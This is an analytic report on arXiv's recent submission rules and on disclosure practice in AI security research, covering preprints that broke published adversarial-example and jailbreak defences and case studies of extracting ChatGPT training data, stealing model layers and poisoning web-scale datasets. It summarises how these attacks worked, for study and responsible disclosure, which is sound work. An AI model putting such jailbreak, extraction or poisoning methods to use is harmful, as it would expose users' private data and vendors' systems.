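In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it, The Decoder reported. arXiv said that language models had made such papers easy to mass-produce, and that many of the reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies. It did not consider the rule new, because reviews and position papers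 had never been on its list of accepted types and moderators had let them in at their discretion.

Under arXiv's tighter rules, a team can still post a new attack on a chatbot before peer review, but a paper that argues for a 90-day embargo on such attacks, or reviews the attacks published so far, must pass peer review first. In the second submission round for the 2027 USENIX Security Symposium, 100 days pass between the deadline and the decision, and a rejection would mean starting again elsewhere. The team can post its argument on a blog in the meantime, but it won't appear in arXiv's mailings. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including research on the social effects of technology, so an experiment on disclosure or a survey of vendors should still be able to go straight to arXiv.

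Other servers were poor substitutes for arXiv that winter. SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, did not accept papers about AI models and tests of them for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to relieve moderators and encourage authors working on AI to find other outlets. OSF Preprints, a general server, had already suspended submissions in August 2025, according to Cutts.

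### Endorsement and English versions

Since 21 January 2026, every new arXiv author has needed an endorsement from an established one. Gault notes that an academic email address was enough before then. Freelance security researchers usually have no such address, so most of them presumably needed an endorser already. The change affected students and new university staff more, since they could previously rely on their university email addresses.

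Most newcomers will probably find an endorser, since those who reach the leading security conferences mostly have an experienced co-author who could endorse them. A freelancer working alone may have to ask a stranger, who might reasonably want to read the paper first. If the paper describes a flaw the vendor has not yet fixed, the stranger then learns about it during the embargo. Researchers in that position would do well to get endorsed before they have anything sensitive to show.

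In February 2026, arXiv also began requiring an English version of every paper. Ralph Wijers, then chair of its editorial advisory council, told Physics Today that moderators cannot judge papers in languages they cannot read, and that papers in English reach more people. The announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within several weeks, which arXiv's administrators called record pushback.

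### Year-long bans

Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported that arXiv announced in May 2026 that it would ban authors for a year if their papers contained invented references or other obvious signs of unchecked AI output. Authors may still use language models. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on arXiv's moderation team, said that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, according to TechSpot.

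arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence". Examples are a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. arXiv looks for suspect papers with a detection program and also takes complaints from readers. After the year is up, an author can ask to return, but in some cases arXiv will accept only peer-reviewed work at first, typically until the author has submitted three such papers.

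A detection program could flag attack papers for the model output and prompts they quote as evidence. A study of how to trick a chatbot into inventing sources will probably print some of them, and a paper on prompt injection may contain instructions addressed to a model. The high standard of evidence should protect the authors from a ban, but they may still have to wait while a moderator reads the paper.

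Shared responsibility is the greater risk for a security group. arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed, so one member's false reference could bar the whole team from posting for a year. If the team found a serious flaw during that year, it could publish on its own website or wait for a conference, but it would not have arXiv's mailings to announce the work or arXiv's dated record to show who was first.

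It is unclear how consistently arXiv can enforce the bans. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes a critic who doubts that arXiv's staff can police so many papers and points out that its mission is to share research quickly rather than to check its quality.

On 1 July 2026, arXiv left Cornell University, its home for 25 years, and became an independent nonprofit. The move did not in itself change what authors may post.

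### The limit of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month, in any field, and three active submissions at once. Moderators had previously restrained unusually prolific submitters case by case. Avasthi explains that only the person who submits a paper uses up one of the two monthly places, and that a rejected paper counts towards the limit but a paper its author pulls before the announcement does not. This exception is useful in security, since a team can pull a paper without losing a place if the vendor asks for more time. Revised versions have a separate limit of one a week, which starts after a paper's fifth version.

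Large groups can mostly avoid the limit. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expected big collaborations to have different co-authors submit papers. A laboratory with five eligible members could post ten papers a month that way, and a group that wants to publish three related attacks on the day an embargo ends needs only two submitters. A researcher working alone can still post 24 papers a year, which is more than almost anyone writes without AI help.

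Held papers could cause more trouble. If they count as active, someone who submits two in October and has both held could submit only one in November until a moderator clears the first two. Dietterich, who now chairs the editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that good papers can wait "days or weeks" because a small share of authors submit so many poor ones. Such waits are not typical in cs.LG or cs.CR, and waits across arXiv showed no sustained increase up to mid-2026. Papers filed under computers and society, which might include an argument about disclosure policy, have tended to wait longer.

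A sound attack paper delayed for three weeks would lose about a seventh of the typical five-month lead over publication at a top security conference. The quarter of papers with the shortest leads would lose nearly half of their lead or more.

The delay would also make the paper appear weeks after the vendor's notice, so users would hear about the fix before anyone could read how the attack worked. That might help people who are slow to install updates, but it would not help companies with similar products, which need the details to check whether they have the same flaw.

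### The argument over the limit

Boboris presents the limit as a stopgap to give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and work out what it should expect of authors who use AI. Before AI tools, she writes, people could in practice produce independent papers only so fast, and moderators had to deal only with those who far exceeded that pace. arXiv objects to low-value papers, including very narrow ones and sets that split a single study into pieces.

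Avasthi replies that arXiv has punished everyone for the conduct of a few. She argues that a business that mass-produces papers can rotate its submitters as easily as a physics collaboration can, while the limit restricts a laboratory that finishes three papers at once, a student posting thesis chapters, or anyone with a conference deadline. Because rejections count toward the limit, she adds, cautious authors may hold back unusual work. She also defends small papers, since a negative result or a minor change to a method can help another laboratory long before a polished article appears. In her view, preprint servers exist so that authors can decide when their work is ready to share.

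Her point about rotating submitters is hard to answer, and arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. She proposes better software instead. Programs could check whether a paper's statistics can be recomputed from its data, and papers that link to their data, code and records could move through quickly while the rest waited for a closer look. Sigurðsson had already told CERN Courier that there are many possible tools, but that testing them and building them into a working system takes a lot of effort, and that they soon go out of date as AI improves and users adapt.

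A fast lane for papers with open data and code would also work badly for attack research. Authors who withhold their code because a flaw is still unfixed would wait longer than those who release everything. arXiv would need an exception for material withheld for safety, and moderators would have to decide which claims of danger to believe.

Cutts is more sympathetic to arXiv. She points out that publishing more papers does not necessarily mean making more progress, and that several journals and conferences have introduced similar limits. A limit on every field looks to her like something of a last resort after several narrower restrictions.

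So far, the limit has not reduced total submissions. October's 42,152 were a record, although October is a day longer than September and the daily average rose by only 1%. Between the same two months of 2025, the daily average in computer science rose by 3.5%, so growth may have slowed a little, but one month is too short to tell. The total is also an imperfect test, because if most people submit one paper a month or fewer, a limit of two could stop the heaviest users and free a good deal of moderators' time while barely changing the total. Figures on support tickets and waiting times since October would be more informative.

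### Screening for danger

None of these changes deals with the harm a paper could do. arXiv still has no written rule on publishing working attacks or notifying vendors of vulnerabilities, although its published grounds for declining a submission cover offensive images in some detail and mention a well-known test image from a nude magazine.

bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, do screen for danger. openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) describes a policy of excluding research that could endanger the public. Dedicated experts examine potential "dual-use research of concern", meaning work that could serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones. They also look at purely computational studies that might pose a biological risk. Sometimes the servers decide that a paper should come out only after peer review.

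arXiv could not simply copy this for attacks on AI systems. A biologist can often judge from the manuscript whether a method is dangerous, and the danger may last for years. The danger of a software flaw depends largely on facts outside the paper, such as whether people still use the product, whether the vendor knows, and whether there is a fix. Authors could answer those questions on the submission form in a few minutes. Checking the answers would mean contacting vendors, which is a lot to ask of volunteers who may already have more than a hundred papers a month to look at.

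Sending an attack paper to peer review before posting it on arXiv would help only partly. USENIX takes 100 days from deadline to decision, slightly longer than the usual 90-day embargo, but the delay helps the vendor only if somebody reports the flaw.

openRxiv is also stricter than arXiv about who may post. Its authors must be identifiable people affiliated with an organisation that it can contact about alleged fraud or misconduct. A similar rule at arXiv would shut out freelance security researchers, who can now get in with an endorsement. On volume, openRxiv is more lenient, and reserves the right to limit particular authors instead of limiting everyone, which is closer to what Avasthi wants. It can perhaps afford to be, since it says it has not yet had the flood of papers that other servers report.

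arXiv accepts quantitative biology, so researchers whose computational study bioRxiv declined as too dangerous could submit it to arXiv, where no written rule would require anyone to assess the danger.

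## Preprints that broke published defences

In three preprints from 2018, 2020 and 2025, overlapping groups of researchers attacked 34 published defences for machine-learning models and broke or badly weakened 32 of them. These corrections are the best-documented benefit of fast, open publication in adversarial machine learning. It is less clear whether they have led to better defences.

### How posting on arXiv first became normal

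Machine-learning researchers' habit of posting papers before review comes partly from ICLR, which told authors to put their papers for its 2013 meeting on arXiv and send the organisers a link. Reviewers then published their comments on papers that anyone could already read. In ICLR's *Publication Model*, the organisers said they wanted to separate sharing results from judging them. They complained that the usual system sometimes left influential ideas in "reviewing purgatory" for months or years and made conferences "somewhat boring".

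For its 2014 meeting, ICLR gave authors until 20 December 2013 to post their papers on arXiv and six more days to register them for review (*Submission*). The organisers kept the arXiv requirement in 2015 and 2016. For 2017, authors uploaded their papers to OpenReview, a public reviewing website, instead of arXiv, but by then many machine-learning researchers posted on arXiv anyway.

Two papers that launched the study of adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs used in evasion attacks, came out during these years. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) showed that image classifiers that did well on ordinary test pictures failed on altered versions that looked the same to a person. They could not fully explain these failures, but suggested that such pictures might be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie very close to nearly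 every ordinary picture.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they respond to their inputs in a largely linear way. They also described a fast way to produce such examples and, as a defence, added them to a model's training data. This method, adversarial training, reduced a model's errors on a standard set of handwritten digits. The paper went on arXiv in December 2014. ICLR sent out its decisions on 20 March 2015 and held the poster session on 9 May, so readers had the paper at least eleven weeks before the decision and more than four months before the poster.

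ICLR's rule covered every submission, so nobody had to decide whether an attack paper should come out early. There was also no obvious vendor to warn, because the weakness affected neural networks in general.

### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Over the next few years, researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues counted 13 papers on such defences at ICLR 2018. They studied nine defences that were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but had no mathematical proof that small changes to an input could not fool it.

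Attackers usually fool an image classifier by calculating its gradient to find the small changes to a picture that will push the model furthest towards a mistake. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of the nine defences they examined worked by making this calculation fail. Pictures that fooled the models still existed, and by searching for them differently, the researchers defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

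One of the defences, thermometer encoding, changed how the model represented colours. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported that the model still classified 80% of pictures correctly when an attacker could shift each colour value by about 3% of its range. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50%, so adding thermometer encoding had made the model easier to attack. Another defence's designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out, and accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero.

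The two defences that performed as claimed both used adversarial training. One had claimed only 16% accuracy under an attack that left the other with more than 70%.

ICLR published its timetable for the 2018 meeting, which makes it possible to work out how much time the preprint saved.

| Event | Date | Days before or after the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR submission deadline | 27 October 2017 | 97 before |
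| ICLR decisions | 29 January 2018 | 3 before |
| Preprint submitted to arXiv | 1 February 2018 | – |
| ICLR opens | 30 April 2018 | 88 after |
| ICML, which published the attack paper, opens | 10 July 2018 | 159 after |

Athalye and colleagues posted their preprint almost three months before ICLR opened, so attendees could learn beforehand that most of these defences did not work. If the paper had first appeared at ICML, the correction would have come 71 days after ICLR opened.

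arXiv deserves only part of the credit. Athalye and colleagues can hardly have broken seven defences in the three days after the decisions. ICLR had moved its submissions to OpenReview for the 2017 meeting, so outsiders could read papers while reviewers were still considering them. The designers of four of the nine defences had also released their complete code. Open reviewing and open code let the attackers start early, and arXiv let them publish as soon as they had finished.

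Waiting for peer review would not have protected anyone who wanted to use these defences, because ICLR's reviewers had accepted all nine.

### Thirteen better-tested defences

After 2018, researchers tested their defences more carefully, mainly by using adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues say in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

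They then checked thirteen of the better-tested defences, chosen from papers at ICLR, ICML and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another leading machine-learning meeting, and posted their results in February 2020. All thirteen performed worse than their papers had reported. Most gave no more protection than the simpler model they were built on.

The designers had usually tried an adaptive attack, but they often reused one that had beaten somebody else's defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. They suspected that the problem was partly due to earlier attack papers, which typically presented only the final, successful attack and not how the attackers found it. They therefore described their work on each defence from the first reading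 onwards, so that designers could learn to test their own.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety, not at random, and when they expected two to fail for the same reason they took only one. They reported every defence they picked, including some that turned out to fail in similar ways. Their result shows that reviewers at three leading conferences could not reliably spot a weak defence, but not what share of all defences would fail. They also acknowledged that some of the underlying ideas might still improve a model's robustness.

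Some corrections came slowly. Five of the thirteen defence papers date from 2020, and the preprint appeared before ICLR met that year. The other eight were older, including one from 2018, so anyone relying on that one had to wait more than a year for the correction. Posting on arXiv shortens the time between finding a flaw and reporting it, but someone still has to look for the flaw.

### Telling the designers first

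Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the team behind each of the thirteen defences and offered code or adversarial examples for checking the results. Twelve teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

In 2020, the researchers whose defences had been broken looked at the results and accepted them, though they had the most reason to object. Few people do this work. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three re-evaluations and Florian Tramèr co-wrote two. The researchers' agreement is therefore valuable evidence for a reader who might worry that one small group is judging everyone else's work.

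Contact with a defence's designers can also make an attack paper fairer. Athalye and colleagues thank researchers behind five of the seven defences they broke for discussing their methods. One group told them that its method was meant for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence. The designers of another defence told them that it might do better against an attacker who knew less about it. The paper includes both points. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), a later study of methods for detecting adversarial examples, thanks the designers of those methods for answering questions and agreeing to share their code.

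Tramèr and colleagues described their approach as "in the spirit of responsible disclosure", but they had an easier task than someone who finds a flaw in a product. A defence that exists only in a paper has no users to protect, and there is no patch to wait for, so an embargo would serve little purpose. Its designers check the attack mainly to catch mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues could also release the code for all their attacks, which might have put users at risk if the target had been a service with customers.

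The distinction is not always clear, because a company may have built a published defence into its product without telling the researchers who designed it. An attacker who contacts only those researchers would then not reach the company, which most needs to know.

### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025, much of the field had moved from image classifiers to chatbots and other language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

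The designers had generally tested their defences against fixed collections of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues thought this was worse than the way researchers had tested image classifiers a decade earlier, and attributed it partly to the greater difficulty of testing language models. A program that needed little computing power could find adversarial examples for image classifiers far better than any person, so thorough tests were easy to run. In 2025, skilled people were still better than programs at attacking language models. A proper test therefore needed expert attackers or a lot of computing power, and many designers used neither.

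These defences had also been public for varying lengths of time before the preprint broke them. One had come out three months earlier, in July 2025, and another in February 2024.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that others could misuse their automated attacks. They published because they thought silence was more dangerous, since people would go on building and deploying defences that only seemed to work. For part of the study they held an online contest with more than 500 participants, and they told the companies whose models they used about its purpose and scope. Their ethics statement does not mention warning the designers of the defences.

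Such a warning would have mattered more than in 2020, because some of the twelve defences were filters intended for real applications, including a proprietary Google product. Google presumably knew about the work, since several of the authors were at Google DeepMind. Even so, the study falls between an academic re-evaluation and an attack on a product.

### The argument over progress

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) think the field has become good at attacks but is stuck on defences. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, they write that after a decade of research, the community seems no closer to securing AI applications, apart from giving models additional training.

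They blame this partly on the standards that followed the 2018 re-evaluation. They argue that reviewers, having seen so many defences fail, expect a new one to be almost perfect, even against future attacks by someone with unlimited access to the model. Reviewers often suspect that the testing was inadequate without being able to point to a flaw, and authors rarely have time to run enough extra tests before the decision. Even if a defence is published, the next re-evaluation may break it. Researchers therefore have little reason to work on defences.

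Eykholt and colleagues argue that attack papers are judged less strictly. Their example is a paper from the 2023 USENIX Security Symposium about a hospital system that detects improper access to patients' records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to have full access to the detection model. In one version, the attacker also knows of 24,749 record accesses, about 30% of a week's total. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of only 140. This comparison is rough, because staff may open a patient's record several times and can also observe their colleagues, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 170 to one.

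They would rather protect the whole system than the model alone. A real model usually sits behind passwords, monitoring and other security measures. An attacker may have to send it many strange queries to prepare an attack, and a defender could notice them. A measure that only slows the attacker down can still be useful if it gives staff time to react.

Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, saw no point in artificially limiting an attacker's computing power. They said that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Nasr and colleagues similarly would not count a defence as truly secure if someone could break it by running ordinary hardware for a day, but they accepted that filters can be useful because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

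The two sides are partly answering different questions. Athalye and colleagues tested each of the nine defences under the conditions its designers had set, so seven of them did not fail because of an unreasonable standard. If the designers had claimed only that their defences would delay an attacker, the fair test would have been whether the defences did so. Eykholt and colleagues complain that reviewers would not accept a paper with such a modest claim. They may be right, and because ICLR makes its rejections public, someone could check by comparing how often it accepts attack and defence papers of similar quality.

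Some of the imbalance would exist whatever reviewers did, because attack papers can settle questions that defence papers usually cannot. One working attack can refute a claim that a model is secure, but no number of failed attacks can prove the claim. According to Nasr and colleagues, a test can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), first posted in February 2025, makes a second argument, that the problems themselves have become harder to define, solve and measure. Its co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who helped to expose the broken defences.

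In early work on images, a researcher could limit an attacker to changing each pixel by 8 steps on a scale of 255 and count the model's mistakes. Even that problem remains largely unsolved. With a chatbot, the attacker can write anything, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but that model may judge badly or be open to attack itself. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other people may be unable to repeat a result. Researchers could therefore have trouble recognising a real improvement.

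Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true in general, but they distinguish typical attacks from the strongest ones, against which they see little improvement. They also expect rare failures to matter more as models become more capable. Another objection is that the work looks harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues still see a place for simpler problems, and want authors to state whether an attack paper reveals a practical danger or is meant to advance scientific understanding. A loosely defined problem can be good enough for showing a clear danger, but for advancing understanding they recommend narrow problems with precise measures of success.

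The reply to both groups is that exposing a false defence is progress in itself. A company that knows its chatbot's filter is useless can keep the chatbot away from anything important, such as confidential email it might otherwise have let the chatbot read. Other researchers have valued such work highly. ICML gave the 2018 paper a best paper award, as Adrian Colyer (2018) noted on his computer-science blog.

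The re-evaluations also seem to have encouraged adaptive testing and made designers more willing to share their code, at least for a while. Complete code was available for four of the nine defences in 2018, while Tramèr and colleagues could get it for all thirteen in 2020, sometimes by asking. But the thirteen defences still failed, and much of the improvement in testing was lost when the field turned to language models.

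Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues described in their 2014 preprint, was the main defence to survive. Ten years later, Eykholt and colleagues still considered it the simplest way to measurably improve a model's robustness against altered inputs. It is only a partial defence, but it beats many more elaborate ones.

None of this shows that faster publication caused the field's progress, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed if researchers had waited for journals and conferences. The 2018 preprint came out about five months before its formal publication, which helped people choosing a defence that spring. But the underlying problem has lasted more than ten years, so slow publication is probably not the reason it remains unsolved.

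### What happens to a broken defence

Even when a preprint quickly shows that a defence fails, someone who finds only the original paper may not know this unless the defence's designers post a revised version that mentions the attack. No study seems to have measured how often people keep citing or using defences after others have broken them.

The available evidence is indirect. Eykholt and colleagues found 31 defences against altered inputs in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library for testing AI security. All 31 either filter the model's inputs or try to make the model itself more robust, as the defences in the re-evaluations generally did. Eykholt and colleagues do not say how many of the 31 are broken, and finding broken defences in the library would not prove that anyone relies on them, because people who test attacks need old defences to practise on.

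Citation counts would be hard to interpret for a similar reason. Athalye and colleagues cite every defence they broke, and so will anyone who uses one as an example of failure. A useful study would have to separate these citations from those by authors who still treat the defence as sound. The 32 defences that failed in the three re-evaluations would be a manageable place to start, since the date each failure became public is known.

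## How authors disclosed attacks on deployed AI systems

An attack on a product such as ChatGPT can affect the company that runs it and the people who use it, so researchers have to decide whom to warn, how long to wait before publishing, and whether to publish everything they know. Researchers who break a defence that exists only in a paper can email its designers and publish soon afterwards.

The two disclosures with the fullest timelines here involved OpenAI's models. In both, the researchers followed the software industry's custom of waiting about 90 days before publishing. Vendors blocked the attacks or made them more expensive, but the underlying weaknesses remained. Disclosure practices vary far more among preprints from 2026. One team told four vendors, and one author told none. In two cases the authors withheld their successful prompts but released the software that produced them.

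### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and anyone who can make a model repeat that data may obtain private information. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) made ChatGPT repeat its training data about 150 times as often as normal. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than ten thousand passages. The output often included real contact details.

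The researchers describe the disclosure in a web post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. The table combines its dates with one from the paper.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days before or after the notice to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | One of the researchers notices odd output while working on another paper | 50 before |
| 31 July | The team finds that the output matches public training data | 30 before |
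| Early August | Outsiders notice the same odd behaviour | About four weeks before |
| 30 August | The team sends OpenAI a draft of the paper | – |
| 28 November | The team releases the paper | 90 after |

The embargo lasted exactly 90 days. On 31 July, the team understood what it had found, but it took another 30 days to send OpenAI a full draft. A short message in the first week of August would have given OpenAI several more weeks' notice without delaying the paper.

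The method was already public during the 90-day embargo. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that several other people had come across it by early August, and they cite a Twitter post as an example. Those people did not realise that the model was repeating its training data, so the team was mainly withholding that finding.

On the day of release, the researchers published the prompt and 100 of the longest passages they had recovered. Users' safety therefore depended on what OpenAI had changed by then, which the researchers do not describe in their disclosure statement. 404 Media reported in *Google Researchers Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* that OpenAI had patched the flaw, and ChatGPT refused when the outlet tried to repeat the attack.

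A reporter at The Decoder tried the attack and got mixed results. GPT-4 blocked it, and a GPT-3.5 model leaked nothing through OpenAI's API. The same type of model on Microsoft's cloud service still drifted into unrelated text, though the reporter could not confirm that any of it came from the training data. If it did, the fix had reached OpenAI's service but not Microsoft's. The researchers do not list Microsoft among the companies they told, although OpenAI may have passed the warning on.

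Even a complete patch for the attack would have left the underlying problem. In their post, the researchers distinguish an exploit, a particular attack, from a vulnerability, the flaw that makes it possible. A filter can easily stop one kind of prompt, but the researchers expected the vulnerability to be much harder to repair, because ChatGPT had memorised a good deal of its training data and could depart from the behaviour it had learned as a chatbot. They warned that other exploits might look nothing like theirs. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the version of the work that appeared at ICLR, describes two attacks that recover training data, which is consistent with that warning.

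### Part of a commercial model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the complete final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They also worked out the width of these and three other models, which often corresponds to a model's overall size. They saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, but believed they were the first to extract any precise information from a deployed language model.

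The researchers' web post about the attack has the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), and gives most of the dates. The last date comes from the stamp on the paper's first arXiv version.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The researchers discover the method but see no interesting use for it |
| October 2023 | They realise that it would work on commercial models |
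| November 2023 | They build a working version |
| December 2023 | They notify vendors |
| By 3 March 2024 | Google changes its interface, and OpenAI follows on 3 March |
| 11 March 2024 | They submit the paper to arXiv |

The researchers do not give the day in December, so the embargo could have lasted anywhere from 71 to 101 days. They write that Google made its changes after a standard 90-day period and that OpenAI followed shortly afterwards. If the full 90 days had passed by 3 March, the researchers sent the notices between 1 and 4 December, and the embargo lasted 98 to 101 days.

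Both vendors seem to have acted around the deadline. They may have hurried because of it, or the change may have taken three months to design and test.

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before extracting any parameters, and they tested only the five models that the permission covered. After OpenAI confirmed their results, the researchers deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they left the widths of two GPT-3.5 models out of the paper, but they published the widths of the three older models because OpenAI had since retired them. They did not extract the final layers of the GPT-3.5 models, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

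The researchers published the method in full, along with possible defences. Google and OpenAI chose one of the simpler defences, limiting how users could combine two features of their interfaces. The researchers had found the attack ten times cheaper with both features than with one. After the change, an extraction that used to cost $20 might cost about $200, and the $8,000 extraction might cost $80,000, which would deter a curious student but perhaps not a rival company.

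A vendor could have stopped the attack completely by removing one of the features, but some customers had legitimate uses for it. Anthropic had never offered the feature and was not vulnerable.

In this case too, other people found the flaw independently. Carlini and colleagues cite a paper by Finlayson and others that reported it at about the same time. They take this as evidence that malicious people would probably have found it as well, and as a reason to publish. It is also a reason to keep embargoes short, because attackers may already know about a flaw while a vendor waits three months.

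### Training data with no single owner

In the first two cases, a vendor could change its service for everyone. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had no such vendor to contact when they showed, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, that an outsider could have tampered with ten popular collections of training images. Each collection is a list of web addresses, and users download the pictures themselves, so a picture may have changed since the maintainers listed it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either of two large collections. Earlier research had found that this share was enough for some poisoning attacks.

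A second attack affected the copies of Wikipedia that developers use for training. An attacker could get false material into a copy even if Wikipedia's editors removed it from the website within minutes.

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten image collections and warned Wikipedia about the second attack. They also wrote patches for the most popular program for downloading such collections. They measured the collections in May and August 2022 and posted the preprint in February 2023. They do not say when they sent the notices, so the maintainers could have had several months or only a few days before the preprint appeared.

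The recommended fix for the image collections is a fingerprint for each picture, a short code calculated from the file. A download program can compare fingerprints and reject any picture that has changed. Six of the ten collections adopted this. The check removes the flaw for anyone who uses it, which neither of the fixes for OpenAI's models did, because this flaw was in how people distributed the data and programmers could correct it without changing a trained model.

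The check also rejects pictures whose owners have harmlessly resized or cropped them. It does not protect the four collections that had not adopted it, or copies that people downloaded earlier. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in a random order or holding back recent edits until trusted editors had time to reverse bad ones. Their disclosure statement mentions the warning to Wikipedia but does not mention any change in response.

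### Disclosure statements from 2026

Five preprints from 2026 tested ways to get language models to break their safety rules, and their authors handled disclosure differently. Rivasseau (*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*) and Wang, Li and colleagues (*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*) told vendors and gave dates. Owiredu-Ashley (*ADVERSA*) told nobody and explained why. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (*ContextualJailbreak*) say they share their successful prompts only with the affected vendors. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*) tested only models that anyone can download.

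| Preprint | Vendors told | When | Replies | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivasseau | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Anthropic in April and on 20 May 2026, the others on 20 May | Anthropic: no meaningful feedback, but one researcher answered. OpenAI: replies within days. Google: none | Code |
| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic | 21 January 2026 | None reported, process still under way | Harmful requests within the prompts, and the models' answers |
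| Owiredu-Ashley | None | – | – | Attack prompts and two of the five test tasks |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | "Affected" vendors, not named | No date | None reported | Database of successful prompts |
| Mohammedalamen and colleagues | No mention | – | – | Successful prompts |

Rivasseau contacted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through different channels, so it would be unfair to rank the companies by their responses. Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address twice, found no other way to report a jailbreak, and then emailed individual researchers whose addresses were on Anthropic's papers. One researcher replied and promised to pass a detailed report to the right teams. OpenAI had a dedicated form, and its support staff thanked Rivasseau and forwarded the findings. For Google, Rivasseau used the reporting function in the Gemini chatbot, but those reports may never reach the people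 who handle security.

Still, disclosure can depend on finding the right address. Rivasseau had a working attack on three companies' models but could be sure that only one company had received it through an official channel.

By 5 June, a Gemini model had begun giving shorter and less harmful answers to the attack. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which no longer let users turn off a feature that interfered with the attack. Rivasseau had recommended this change to Anthropic and would like to think the report played a part, but does not claim to know. Rivasseau notes that the attack may still get past the separate filters that check a conversation for harmful content, so this fix, too, may be only partial.

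Rivasseau states that the findings will stay unreleased for now to give the companies time, but the preprint is on arXiv and explains how the attack works. Rivasseau withheld only the code. Rivasseau may have written the statement for a conference's confidential review and then posted it online unchanged.

### Whom to tell when many models share a flaw

Nasr and colleagues could report their ChatGPT attack to just one company because it did not work on any other commercial model they tried. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou and others, described jailbreaks that did carry over from one family of models to another. Researchers who find such an attack have no obvious way to identify every vendor they should warn, because it may also work on models they never tested or that have not yet been released.

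Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found that the success of the same jailbreaks can vary widely between models. They developed 40 jailbreaks on a model that OpenAI had released for download, then tried them unchanged on five models that vendors run on their own servers. By their measure, 36 worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 28 worked on both GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and only seven worked on one Claude model and six on another. OpenAI and Google clearly had more to fix, but Anthropic would presumably also want to hear about the attacks that worked on its models.

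Carlini and colleagues disclosed their model-stealing attack to every service they knew to be vulnerable, and also to several popular services that were not, in case a variation worked there. This approach has few drawbacks when there are only a few large vendors to notify. With dozens of recipients, each extra notice makes a leak more likely, especially from companies that gain little from the warning and so have less reason to keep it confidential.

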